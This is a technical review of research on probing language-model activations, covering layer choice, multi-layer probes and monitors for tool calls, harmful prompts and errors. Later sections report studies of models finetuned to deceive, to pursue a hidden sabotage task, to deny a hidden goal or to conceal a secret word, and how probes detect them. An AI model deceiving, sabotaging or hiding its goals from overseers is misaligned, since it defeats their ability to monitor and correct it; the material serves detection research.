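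They then replaced one activation at a time in the "discuss" prompt with its counterpart from the "build" prompt, a method called activation patching. Patching the verb restored the call in early layers. In later layers, patching the last token of the prompt restored it, as attention had by then carried the information there. Patching the last token at layer 24 of 36 restored the call in every held-out pair, so the state at this single token could determine the call with a third of the layers still to come. Patching it at the final layer would be less informative, because this would copy the vector from which the model computes its first token and so necessarily restore the call.

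Gong and colleagues average the difference between the paired activations at this point and call the result the tool-call vector. Adding it on the held-out "discuss" prompts made the model call a tool every time, and subtracting it on the "build" prompts stopped every call. The same direction, rescaled, also controlled all calls in tests with web search, database queries and email. In long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, adding the vector started a call at 70.0% of the points where the model would have replied in text, but subtracting it stopped only 36.7% of calls. Random vectors of the same size changed at most 1.5% of these decisions, so the tool-call vector clearly matters there, but calls in realistic settings evidently don't depend on it alone.

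These experiments establish control over tool calling more firmly than any probe accuracy could. They show less about need in Cheng and colleagues' sense, because the model is equally able to solve the coding task under both prompts in a pair, which differ in whether the user asks for an action.

This second kind of need seems strongly linked to behaviour. The formatting instructions in the prompt make the model tend to call a tool by default. The average probability of a call was 0.85 for neutrally worded requests and 0.004 for requests with verbs such as "discuss". Gong and colleagues attribute the drop to features in layers 21 to 23 that signal that no tool is necessary and counteract the default. A model could therefore respond when the wording of a request shows that no tool is needed, yet make little use of information about its own limitations.

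### Detecting invented entities

The same question arises when a model should answer "I don't know". Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, tested Gemma 2-2B on 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two groups perfectly, but the model still made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented entities.

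In four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the cosine between a direction for detecting invented entities and one for refusing to answer was between 0.12 and 0.20. Each direction was the difference between the average unembedding rows for two hand-picked lists of words, so neither came from a trained probe. The detection direction favours openings such as "Unfortunately" and "I" over "The" and "Paris", while the refusal direction favours "cannot" and "I" over "The" and "Yes".

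The overlap between these lists could account for much of the result. "I" counts in favour in both directions, "The" counts against in both, and "It" counts in favour in one and against in the other. Detection uses ten words with weights of ±1/5 and refusal uses eight with weights of ±1/4. If all the words' rows were equally long and perpendicular, the overlap alone would give

cos = (1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / (√0.4 × √0.5) ≈ 0.11

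Real rows are not perpendicular, so this is only a rough guide. Still, it makes the similar values across models less surprising and may explain why Gemma 2-2B's cosine was the same before and after instruction tuning.

A detection direction computed from the activations in Gemma 2-2B had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction, so the conclusion does not rest on the word lists alone. But this direction also had a cosine of only 0.11 with the hand-picked detection direction, although both separated invented from real entities almost perfectly. Two directions can therefore carry the same information and still be almost perpendicular, so a cosine near zero is weak evidence that two computations are separate.

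The angle does not predict behaviour either. Llama-3.2-1B, with a cosine of 0.20, refused every question about an invented entity. Galeone and colleagues take this as evidence that detecting and refusing are independent abilities. They acknowledge that some information about which entities are invented must affect refusal, because the model answers questions about real ones. That information could travel through a direction they did not measure or through a nonlinear computation.

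Their interventions provide better evidence of a gap. Adding the detection direction computed from the activations made refusals less common, even though that direction identified invented entities perfectly. Adding the hand-picked direction reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%, so a direction nearly perpendicular to refusal could still affect behaviour. But for a choice between two output formats, a single direction both identified the format and changed it in every test. The researchers conclude that the cosine cannot predict whether steering will work.

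### Recognising deception afterwards

A signal can also be absent when it would matter. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen3-32B on unethical answers, which made it much more likely to predict that it would reply deceptively. When asked afterwards to judge its deceptive replies, the finetuned model still identified 95% to 99% of them as deceptive. Probes recovered this recognition from the activations with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96, but Asad and colleagues found no evidence that it was active while the model generated the replies.

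The model may therefore recognise the deception only when it processes the finished reply. The signal could still be present during generation in a form that these probes cannot detect. But a high AUROC on finished replies is no evidence that the model recognised the deception in time to avoid it. Separately, some deception probes detect an instruction to lie instead of the lie itself.

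## Reading several layers at once

A probe that reads several layers, like Sun and colleagues' tool-need probe, removes the need to pick a single layer. It can also combine different evidence about the same property from different layers. However, it is larger, so it usually needs more labelled examples. Published results are often good, but few show how much of the gain comes from the extra layers.

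### Averaging, concatenating and weighting

The simplest method is to train a separate linear probe at each layer and average their scores. With six layers of width d, this takes 6(d + 1) parameters. Averaging helps when the probes make different mistakes. If the noise in each score has the same variance, and the noise at any two layers has correlation ρ, averaging the six scores multiplies the noise variance by (1 + 5ρ)/6, which is 0.42 if ρ = 0.3 but 0.92 if ρ = 0.9. Nearby layers share most of their residual stream, so their probes probably make similar mistakes and averaging them helps little.

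Concatenation joins the activations into one long vector and trains one probe on it:

s = w₁·h(ℓ₁) + w₂·h(ℓ₂) + … + w₆·h(ℓ₆) + b

This has almost the same number of parameters, 6d + 1, but training fits all the weights together. The probe can therefore subtract one layer's activations from another's, which isolates what the layers in between added to the residual stream. In the invented example below, a coordinate records only the topic at layer 10, and the model adds a refusal signal to that coordinate by layer 20.

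| Prompt | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layer 20 minus layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, topic A | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Refused, topic B | −3 | −2 | 1 |
| Answered, topic A | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Answered, topic B | −3 | −4 | −1 |

A probe at layer 10 has an AUROC of 0.5, and one at layer 20 has 0.75. Averaging the two probes doesn't help, because the probe trained on layer 10 alone learns a weight of zero. A probe trained on both layers concatenated reaches 1.0, because it can use layer 10 to subtract the topic from the layer 20 signal. A probe at layer 20 alone could also do this if another coordinate at that layer still recorded the topic, which is likely in a real model with thousands of coordinates.

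Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, learn weights that change from prompt to prompt. Their scoring gate first combines the tokens within each layer into a summary vector xᵢ, and then combines the summaries of all layers:

αᵢ = exp(tanh(u·xᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(tanh(u·xⱼ))

v = Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢ

A linear classifier takes v as input. Each layer has its own vector u for weighting tokens, and one more u weights the layers. The gates therefore need (L + 2)d parameters for a model with L layers, counting the initial vector as an extra layer. The classifier applies the same weights to every layer's summary, which suits properties whose direction changes little with depth. A probe on concatenated layers can use a different direction at each layer.

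### Toxic prompts and learned weights

Meyoyan and Del Corro tested the gate on Llama-3.2-3B, mainly with two datasets of harmful and harmless prompts, ToxicChat and WildGuardMix. They compared it with plain pooling, which takes the mean or maximum over tokens and layers, and with a larger probe that uses multi-head attention across tokens and across layers. The table gives F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts that were flagged with the share of flagged prompts that were harmful.

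| Probe | Added parameters | ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | Trained on WildGuardMix, tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 0.003 million | 73.5 | 82.8 | 53.3 |
| Scoring gate | 0.10 million | 80.5 | 86.0 | 64.8 |
| Multi-head attention | 35 million | 84.5 | 88.6 | 72.9 |

All three probes read every layer, so these differences reflect better weighting and greater capacity, not the benefit of adding layers. The closest thing to a single-layer comparison is SentriLlama, an earlier method that cuts the same model off at a chosen layer and trains a classifier there. It was slightly more accurate than the attention probe on two sets of film reviews (95.8% against 95.2%, and 95.9% against 95.4%), but clearly less accurate on a dataset with several emotions (82.2% against 87.7%). One good layer seems to have been enough for simple sentiment.

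Meyoyan and Del Corro also inspected the gate's weights on ToxicChat. For prompts that it classified as toxic, the weight was spread over layers 17 to 28, and no single layer dominated in any group of prompts. They take this as evidence that the safety signal is distributed across depth. But the formula itself prevents any layer from dominating. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, one layer's weight can be at most e², or about 7.4, times another's. With 29 states to combine, the largest possible weight is

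e / (e + 28/e) ≈ 0.21

so even if one layer held the entire signal, the gate would have to put 79% of the weight elsewhere.

### Detecting sabotage from six layers

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compares averaging with probes that read the layers jointly. All the probes use six layers, at 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90% of the model's depth. Their training data is FIBS, a collection of about 163,000 transcripts, half of which contain a statement the model had reason to know was false.

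Two of the four probes use only one token and average the scores of per-layer probes, which are either linear probes or small neural networks. The other two use every token in the last exchange. Early-fusion covariance (EFC) concatenates the six layers at each token, projects the result to 64 dimensions, and classifies the mean and covariance over tokens. The axial probe is a small transformer that alternates between attention over tokens and attention over layers. The next table compares the sizes of these probes and the earlier constructions for a model with 32 layers of width 4,096.

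| Probe | Layers read | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one layer | 1 | 4,097 |
| Linear, six layers concatenated | 6 | 24,577 |
| Average of six linear probes | 6 | 24,582 |
| Scoring gate | all | about 143,000 |
| EFC | 6 | 3,178,881 |
| Average of six small networks | 6 | 6,294,534 |
| Axial | 6 | 7,347,969 |

The main tests used AI agents that were told to pursue a hidden task alongside the user's. After each step, Hollinsworth and colleagues appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared each probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". The probes therefore detect actions the agent has already taken. The strongest reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two sets of agent tasks. The best monitors that read only the visible transcript reached 0.977 and 0.976.

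Part of this lead may arise because the activations reflect the agent's secret instructions, which the text monitors could not see. But detecting the instructions alone would not be enough, because steps before the agent began the hidden task counted as innocent.

Reading the layers jointly made little difference in most of the larger models, where the four probes scored within 0.05 of each other on SHADE-Arena. The exception was Kimi K3, where the EFC and axial probes scored 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the average of linear probes and 0.94 for the average of small networks.

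Hollinsworth and colleagues come closest to a single-layer result on held-out FIBS transcripts from Qwen3.5-397B. The six linear probes, scored separately, had a mean AUROC of 0.925. The small networks, reading the same layers and token, had a mean of 0.956, and the joint probes scored 0.997 and 0.998. Nonlinearity alone therefore accounts for about 0.03 of the 0.07 gap between the linear and joint probes. The rest could come from more layers, more tokens or a more expressive probe, and the best single layer may have done better than the mean. The linear probes may also have been undertrained, since their loss was still falling at the highest learning rate tried.

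Probing several layers did not always work better than using the model's own logits. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight versions of a model finetuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The axial probe distinguished false denials from true ones with a median AUROC of 0.908, while comparing the logits for an admission and a denial gave 0.913. At a 1% false-alarm rate on the sabotage tasks, however, the best probe caught more harmful steps than the logits did.

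### Predicting a harmful reply from its first token

*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for single-layer probes alongside a multi-layer one. The probes read the activations just after the first token of the reply and predict whether the complete reply will be harmful, according to three judge models that must all agree. The table gives averages over five datasets for Llama-3.1-8B.

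| Probe | Mean F1 | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 60.90 | 71.50% |
| Best single layer | 59.90 | 70.94% |
| ForeSight | 73.13 | 76.94% |

The layer that Wang and colleagues call "best" had worse test averages than the last layer, so the label cannot be based on those averages. They may have chosen the layer on validation data. The result gives no reason to prefer an intermediate layer for this behaviour.

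ForeSight's lead of 12 points over the last layer is large, but the method changes much more than the number of layers:

1. At each layer, it trains a linear classifier with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
2. It ranks the coordinates by the size of their weights and keeps the top ones until they account for 35% of the total.
3. It groups coordinates that behave similarly across the training prompts, using k-means clustering, and averages each group.
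4. It multiplies each layer's averages by a factor based on that layer's validation F1, and concatenates them.
5. It trains a small neural network on the result.

Separating these effects would require testing a plain linear probe on the concatenated layers, using the same five datasets. Wang and colleagues' other experiments suggest that selection and grouping matter considerably. On Mistral-7B, the full activations of all 32 layers gave an F1 of 80.0, and selecting and grouping them into 640 numbers raised it to 88.3. On the HarmEval dataset with Llama-3.1-8B, the same two steps raised accuracy from 74.4% to 79.1%. Those percentages match 64 and 68 correct predictions out of 86, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

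The reduction probably helps because the datasets are small. Wang and colleagues kept only 428 HarmEval replies for Llama-3.1-8B, including those reserved for testing. A probe on 32 full layers would have to fit 131,072 weights to a few hundred examples. Reading every layer may therefore help here only if the method also discards most of what it reads.

### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic read

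*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from one fixed layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the research focused on how to combine information across tokens. A linear probe averaged over the whole prompt had a weighted test error of 6.18% and missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. A probe that used the highest attention-weighted score from any short window of tokens had an error of 2.64% and missed 3% of those attacks. Since both probes read the same layer, a poor result from a single-layer probe may have more to do with how it combines tokens than with which layer it reads. Google used the findings when it deployed probes in Gemini.

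Anthropic has published research on both single-layer and all-layer probes. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained linear probes on one layer to detect prompts seeking help with biological weapons. In early experiments, probe quality stayed high up to the final layer, so they tried retraining a copy of that layer as a classifier while the original model wrote replies. The retrained layer slightly outperformed a separate classifier that would add about 25% to the model's computation.

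Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining only the last one. Most of the information the classifier needed was therefore already present at the input to the last layer. A linear probe might not be able to extract it there, however, because a retrained layer can compute much more than a linear probe can.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), a study from the University of Washington and Anthropic, compares a linear probe on the last token at one layer with a linear probe on all layers. The all-layer probe, a design from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, scores every token, smooths the scores and takes the highest smoothed score. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the single-layer probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has 100,352, 28 times as many.

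Wu and Wei trained a single-layer probe and an all-layer probe on up to a million labels for concepts such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. In every model family, the single-layer probe needed fewer labels to come close to its lowest possible error. With many labels, the all-layer probe overtook it. This is good evidence that the better choice depends on the number of labels. However, the two probes also read different tokens, so the extra layers may not explain all of the all-layer probe's advantage.

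### Labels, storage and time

Wu and Wei's results give a rough idea of how many labels an all-layer probe needs. For judging whether statements are true with Qwen2.5 models, they fitted the probe's error, defined as 1 − AUROC, as

E = F + (0.5 − F) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N), where F = 0.15 N^(−0.22)

D is the number of labels, N is the model's size in billions of parameters, and F is the lowest error the probe can reach. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the formula predicts an AUROC of 0.68 with 1,000 labels, 0.86 with 10,000 and 0.90 with 100,000. The fit has a typical deviation of 0.03, and the examples were deliberately hard because the true and false statements differ only in the answer. Many refusal and tool-call studies have a few thousand labels or fewer, so a single layer or strong compression may suit them better.

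Storage grows in proportion to the number of layers saved. If a researcher saves activations for every token of 100,000 prompts, each 1,000 tokens long, from a model with 32 layers of width 4,096, using two bytes per number, one layer takes about 0.8 terabytes and all 32 take about 26 terabytes.

| Activations saved | One layer | Six layers | All 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 0.8 GB | 4.9 GB | 26 GB |
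| Every token | 0.8 TB | 4.9 TB | 26 TB |

Reading all tokens takes more computing resources than reading all layers, and doing both multiplies the amount needed. Even with one layer, Kramár and colleagues found that training on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. Researchers can recompute activations during training instead of saving them, but they then have to run the language model again on every pass through the data.

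Running a trained linear probe takes very little compute, however many layers it reads. With 32 layers of width 4,096, it performs about 131,000 multiplications per token, while the model itself performs billions. More elaborate probes add a noticeable delay. Meyoyan and Del Corro measured 26.4 milliseconds for Llama-3.2-3B to process a prompt and produce one token. Pooling added 3.2 milliseconds, the scoring gate 4.5 and multi-head attention 13.8. Running a separate safety model first added 62 to 97 milliseconds.

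A probe at mid-depth can also produce its score earlier. At layer 16 of 32, the score is ready after about half of the model's computation on the prompt, and the system can stop there if the request looks dangerous. A probe that includes the last layer needs the full pass, and ForeSight also needs the model to process the first token of its reply. Odonnat and colleagues propose a fixed site at 60% depth, which keeps most of this advantage without a layer sweep.

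Stopping partway through the model usually saves a chat service little. The saving applies only to requests that the system blocks, and on Meyoyan and Del Corro's timings, stopping halfway would save at most about 13 milliseconds. An all-layer probe on the prompt can still block a request before the user sees any output. The saving is much larger when the model serves only as a classifier, as in SentriLlama, because it can then skip the later layers for every input.

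## What the model's output leaves out

Training a probe requires labels and access to the model's activations, so a probe is worth training only if it predicts something that the model's answer and logits do not. Researchers often find that a probe is more accurate than the model's answer, and many conclude that the model contains information that its answer leaves out. This gap in accuracy has three possible causes, and only one of them is a reason against probing the final layer.

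Suppose a model has to answer "yes" or "no". By the log-odds derivation, it prefers "yes" when the difference between two logits is positive:

m = (u_yes − u_no)·h > 0

where h is the last normalised activation. One possible cause is a threshold in the wrong place. If m is 5 and 4 for two true statements and 3 and 2 for two false ones, the model says "yes" four times and is right twice. Yet m ranks the statements perfectly, and a threshold of 3.5 would classify them all correctly.

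Alternatively, h may encode the truth along a direction orthogonal to u_yes − u_no. The answer then does not depend on that information, but a probe on h can find it. Finally, the truth may be linearly accessible at an earlier layer but no longer at the last one, in which case a final-layer probe also fails.

| Cause of the gap | AUROC of m | Probe on the last layer | Probe on an earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|
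| Wrong threshold | high | high | high |
| Direction that the answer ignores | low | high | high |
| Accessible only earlier | low | low | high |

The usual evidence is a comparison between a middle-layer probe's result and the model's answer. That comparison cannot distinguish between these causes, and several of them can contribute to the same gap between the two.

### A model that always answers yes

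*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports a clear case of a wrong threshold. Qwen3-0.6B was given lists of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Each of the 600 arguments appeared twice, once with a valid conclusion and once with an invalid one that differed by a single edit. In 527 cases, the edit reversed the claim. The model answered "yes" all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe at layer 18 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on logical structures missing from its training data.

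Most of this information was also in the logits. The difference m was positive for every question, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero, but it was usually higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold, again testing it on unseen structures, and accuracy rose to 81.0%. The probe's accuracy was 89.8%, so moving the threshold closed 31 points of the 40-point accuracy gap between the model's answers and the probe. Using the median of m as the threshold worked equally well and requires no labelled examples, but it assumes that half of the conclusions are valid.

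Including four worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect. It moved the average of m to almost exactly zero and raised accuracy to about 82%, while the AUROC of m changed only from 0.880 to 0.893. But the right threshold depends on the prompt. Thresholds fitted on one wording gave between 63% and 83% accuracy on another.

The next table shows how the gap changed in larger models.

| Measurement | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
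|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of the higher of the two logits | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy of m with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of m | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's lead over m shrinks from about 0.08 to about 0.01. The 8B model did worse than the 4B model on written answers because 113 of its answers contained neither "yes" nor "no". Comparing the logits for "yes" and "no" solved this, and fitting a threshold gave no further improvement.

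The probe's small remaining lead matters little in practice. The 4B model got 82 questions wrong, and the probe classified 52 of these (63.4%) correctly. But the probe's overall accuracy of 95.0% implies that it also got about 30 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly. Replacing the model's answer with the probe's would therefore raise accuracy by only 1.8 points.

Changing the threshold cannot correct every fault in the logits. Villuri and colleagues asked the 4B model to answer with arbitrary letters, "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one. With one ordering of the options, the AUROC of the model's logit difference fell to 0.03, meaning that it ranked nearly every pair of valid and invalid conclusions in the wrong order. The logit difference still separated the two classes, but using it required reversing its sign.

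Villuri and colleagues describe the rest of the gap as misalignment between the model's output direction and the information, but their comparison doesn't establish this. The 0.6B model's probe read layer 18 of 28, and a mid-layer probe would also beat m if the information became less accessible in later layers. But probe AUROC levelled off at 0.95 to 0.96 from layer 16. If it stayed there until the last layer, most of the remaining gap comes from information in a direction that doesn't affect the answer.

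The case is less clear for a second task, in which the 0.6B model had to check an ant's final position after two or three moves on a grid. The model again always answered "yes", but m had an AUROC of only 0.587, compared with 0.704 for the probe. The probe did best at layer 18, so some of the information may have become harder to read by the last layer. The probe's score at the last layer would help to show whether this happened.

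The probe's success also doesn't show that the model had computed whether the argument was valid. A probe given only the conclusion reached an AUROC of 0.817, probably because many invalid conclusions are less plausible in themselves. When the valid and invalid conclusions used the same words in different roles, this control's AUROC fell to 0.592 while the probe with premises still reached 0.915, so some of the signal does depend on the argument.

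The visible text may be even more informative when models write their own conclusions. Ten simple features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness in the 4B model with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the activations. Faulty answers were often fragments, which are easy to recognise without looking inside the model.

### Information in the other logits

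A model's output contains far more information than the two logits that decide between "yes" and "no". Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured this extra information in three models that accept images. They showed each model a scene of coloured blocks and asked for a one-word reply on whether the scene contained a particular object. They then trained linear probes to predict properties of that object from the activations or from the logits of the first reply token. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B are typical.

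| Property | Guessing | 2 logits | 30–40 logits | Over 500 logits | Best layer's activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 12% | 14% | 84% | 85% | 85% |
| Shape | 33% | 37% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Size | 50% | 56% | 73% | 87% | 89% |

A few dozen logits contain nearly all the information about the object's colour, so comparing the best layer with the "yes" and "no" logits alone would wrongly suggest that the model had discarded it. The questions sometimes named the colour, but the probes could also recover properties that the question had not mentioned.

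This result rules out the possibility that colour was accessible only earlier. If W_k contains the unembedding rows of k tokens, their logits are W_k h, and a linear probe on them computes

v·(W_k h) + b = (W_kᵀ v)·h + b

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the last normalised activation, so colour must have been linearly accessible there, along directions that affect other tokens but hardly change the choice between "yes" and "no".

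Fedzechkina and colleagues tested four properties of the background objects. Probes predicted two of them with 65% to 67% accuracy from the best layer, but did no better than chance from more than 500 logits. The last layer may have lost these two properties, or they may affect only some of the many thousands of other logits. Probing the last activation directly would distinguish these explanations.

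Many commercial services return only the 20 highest logits. When Fedzechkina and colleagues hid the rest, accuracy for colour in Qwen3-VL-8B dropped to at most 48%. A probe can therefore be useful to someone who has the activations, even if the full set of logits contains the same information.

Cheng and colleagues also found a gap between a model recognising that it needs a tool and calling one. They traced this gap using a probe for the need on the last layer, so the information the probe found was still present just before the output.

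### Controlling for the model's confidence

A probe for errors may do well simply because it detects how confident the model is, which the logits already reveal. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much signal remains once confidence is taken into account. The quantity to predict is the loss on each token of ordinary text, ℓ = −log p(next token), which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Carmichael first fits a regression:

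ℓ ≈ a + b·p_max + c·|h|

Here p_max is the probability of the model's most likely token, and |h| is the length of the activation at the probed layer. A linear probe then learns to predict whether the actual loss is above the fitted value. To evaluate the probe, Carmichael ranks all the variables, removes from the probe's score and the loss whatever the ranks of p_max and |h| explain, and correlates what remains.

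In GPT-2 124M, these controls reduced the correlation between the probe's score and the loss from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, they removed between 43.8% and 75.8% of the correlation, with an average of 60.3%. On average, therefore, more than half of what such a probe seems to detect is available from the model's confidence.

The logits also account for part of the remaining correlation of 0.289, because p_max is a single number and captures only some of their information. Controlling for the entropy of the next-token probabilities as well, which measures how widely they spread, reduced the correlation to 0.211. A badly placed threshold can't explain what remains, because moving a threshold doesn't change the ranks.

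Carmichael tested whether the last layer contains the same information by training a small neural network to predict the loss from that layer's activations, and adding the network's predictions to the controls. The table gives the correlations for nine of the models.

| Model | After controlling for confidence | After also controlling for the last-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 0.288 | 0.140 |
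| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.263 | 0.144 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | −0.002 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.106 | 0.003 |

Little correlation remained in the two larger Llama models, the two Pythia models at the bottom of the table and a second version of Pythia-1.4B. The three Pythia runs all have 24 layers and 16 attention heads, which is the main evidence for the claim in the title. Carmichael acknowledges that architecture cannot be the whole explanation, because Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same depth, width and number of heads but very different scores. Pythia-1.4B also had a correlation of 0.314 early in training and lost most of it later.

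The positive values in the last column suggest that some information is accessible only in earlier layers, but the network on the last layer and the probe have different training targets. The network is trained to predict the whole loss, much of which depends on confidence, while the probe is trained only on the part that confidence does not explain. The network may therefore miss a weak signal that the last layer still contains.

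Applying the same linear probe to the last layer is a fairer test. Carmichael reports that in GPT-2 124M, the probe scored 0.282 at the last of the 12 layers and 0.288 at the best layer, so almost all of the signal beyond confidence was still linearly accessible at the last layer of this model. This gives little reason to avoid the last layer, though it doesn't establish that the two probes detect the same errors.

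The practical benefit of the extra signal was also modest. Carmichael counts a token as an error if its loss is above the median, and lets the probe and a confidence monitor each flag 20% of tokens. In GPT-2 124M, 14.9% of the errors were flagged by the probe but not by the monitor. A random ranking would have reached 13.0%, because it would also flag different tokens from the monitor.

### Hidden words and altered activations

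Some models represent a concept that they have learned not to mention. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) finetuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, each to keep one of five words secret, such as "leaf" or "moon". Half of the copies gave clues without naming the word, and the other half learned to refuse requests for it. Linear probes identified the secret word almost perfectly, even when the model was replying to unrelated requests.

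This is weaker evidence than it appears, because each word belonged to only four copies, and examples from the same copies appeared in both the training and the test data. Bersia and Gaintseva point out that the probe could succeed by recognising a copy from any trace of its finetuning. They therefore also took the difference between a finetuned copy's average layer 18 activations and the original model's, and passed it through the unembedding. The secret word ranked high when a copy was giving clues, but for some copies trained to refuse, it ranked little better than with shuffled labels.

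These results show that a word can be recovered from a model's activations even when the model doesn't output it, but they don't show which of the three causes is responsible. The word's final logit could be unusually high but never the highest, which would resemble a wrong threshold. Checking the word's rank among the final logits would test this, and testing a last-layer probe on new copies would show whether the word could still be recovered at that layer.

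The same study found a similar gap in activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word in 94% of tests on the copies that gave clues and had been trained only on the secret-word task. Oracles trained on copies with the same secret word named it in only 35%. Probes could still find the word inside those oracles, so they too had learned not to report it.

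Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared a probe with a model's report about its own activations. They showed OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations of one sentence, and asked the model which sentence had been altered. The vector was four times as long as a typical activation. The probe, at layer 24 of 64, read the last token of the prompt, where the model had to give its answer.

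| Training stage | Vector added at | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | layer 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | layer 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | layer 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Early in training, the probe was nearly perfect while the model's answers were no better than chance (11.1%). But the probe was trained on 288 labelled examples, and the model had none. A model trained on so little text may not be able to interpret the question, even if its activations contain the answer.

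The same probe still reached 37.2% on a model with random weights, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels, so the signal can exist without training. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model that succeeds at locating an altered sentence does not necessarily have broad access to its own computation.

The comparison at layer 24 does not rule out any of the three causes. The answer is the digit with the highest of nine logits, so a constant preference for certain digits would have the same effect as a wrong threshold. Subtracting each digit's average logit would correct for that preference. If a gap remained, a probe on the last layer could test whether the location was still accessible there. In the untrained network, with a vector half as long, layer 60 was the best to probe, so the signal had not faded by then. But that network had not learned to predict tokens, so its late layers would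 not have specialised in them.

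## Does a layer chosen on one task suit another?

Reusing a good layer from one probe for the next avoids the new labels that another layer sweep would need. This makes sense only if the first sweep's choice of layer is stable. A sweep on a fresh sample of the same kind of prompts would often select a different layer, so it helps to know how stable the best layer is on its original task.

### How reliable is a best layer?

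Suppose that all 32 layers of a model have a true AUROC of 0.95, and that each measured value has an independent standard error of 0.01, roughly what 250 positive and 250 negative test prompts would give. The largest of 32 independent normal errors averages 2.07 standard errors above zero, so the best layer will appear to score about 0.97 even though no layer is better than any other.

Real sweeps test every layer on the same prompts, so the errors are correlated. If any two layers' errors have correlation ρ, the expected maximum is about

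0.95 + 2.07 × 0.01 × √(1 − ρ)

which is 0.957 when ρ = 0.9. The inflated score is then a minor problem, but the location of the peak is as random as before. Each layer still has a 1 in 32 chance of coming first.

When one layer is truly better than another, correlated errors make a sweep more likely to rank the two correctly. If the true difference is 0.01, a sweep with independent errors puts them in the wrong order 24% of the time. This falls to about 1% when the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.9.

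Because peaks are so unstable, it is more useful to ask what a borrowed layer costs than whether two tasks have the same best layer. Let A(ℓ) be the AUROC on the new task of a probe trained for that task at layer ℓ, and let k be the layer that did best on the old task. Then

cost = max A(ℓ) − A(k)

where the maximum is over all layers. Two tasks can have best layers at opposite ends of the model and still have a cost near zero, if the curve for the new task is flat.

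Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, gives an example of a flat curve. Kumar trained linear probes at every layer of four Gemma 3 models to distinguish honest from deceptive answers. The models answered each of the 1,000 factual questions in the main dataset twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give a false answer. The probes read the last token of the answer. Kumar also resampled the examples many times (a bootstrap) to see how much the best layer varied.

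| Model | Layers | Selected layer | Median best layer in the bootstrap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 8 (31% depth) | 13 (50%) | 27–96% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 33 (97% depth) | 6 (18%) | 3–94% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 23 (48% depth) | 31 (65%) | 38–98% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 27 (44% depth) | 26 (42%) | 15–98% |

In the 4B model, the selected layer is at 97% depth, but the bootstrap median is layer 6, at 18%. The bootstrap covered all layers, whereas Kumar excluded the first 30% when selecting one, because a probe there may mostly detect the system prompt. Layer 6 was therefore never eligible. The exclusion may also have determined the choice of layer 8 in the 1B model, since that is the first layer it allows. But it does not explain why the intervals are so wide.

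Kumar notes that the intervals are compatible with an earlier proposal that deception is easiest to detect about two thirds of the way through a model. They are equally compatible with deception being easiest to detect halfway through, because all four intervals include 50%.

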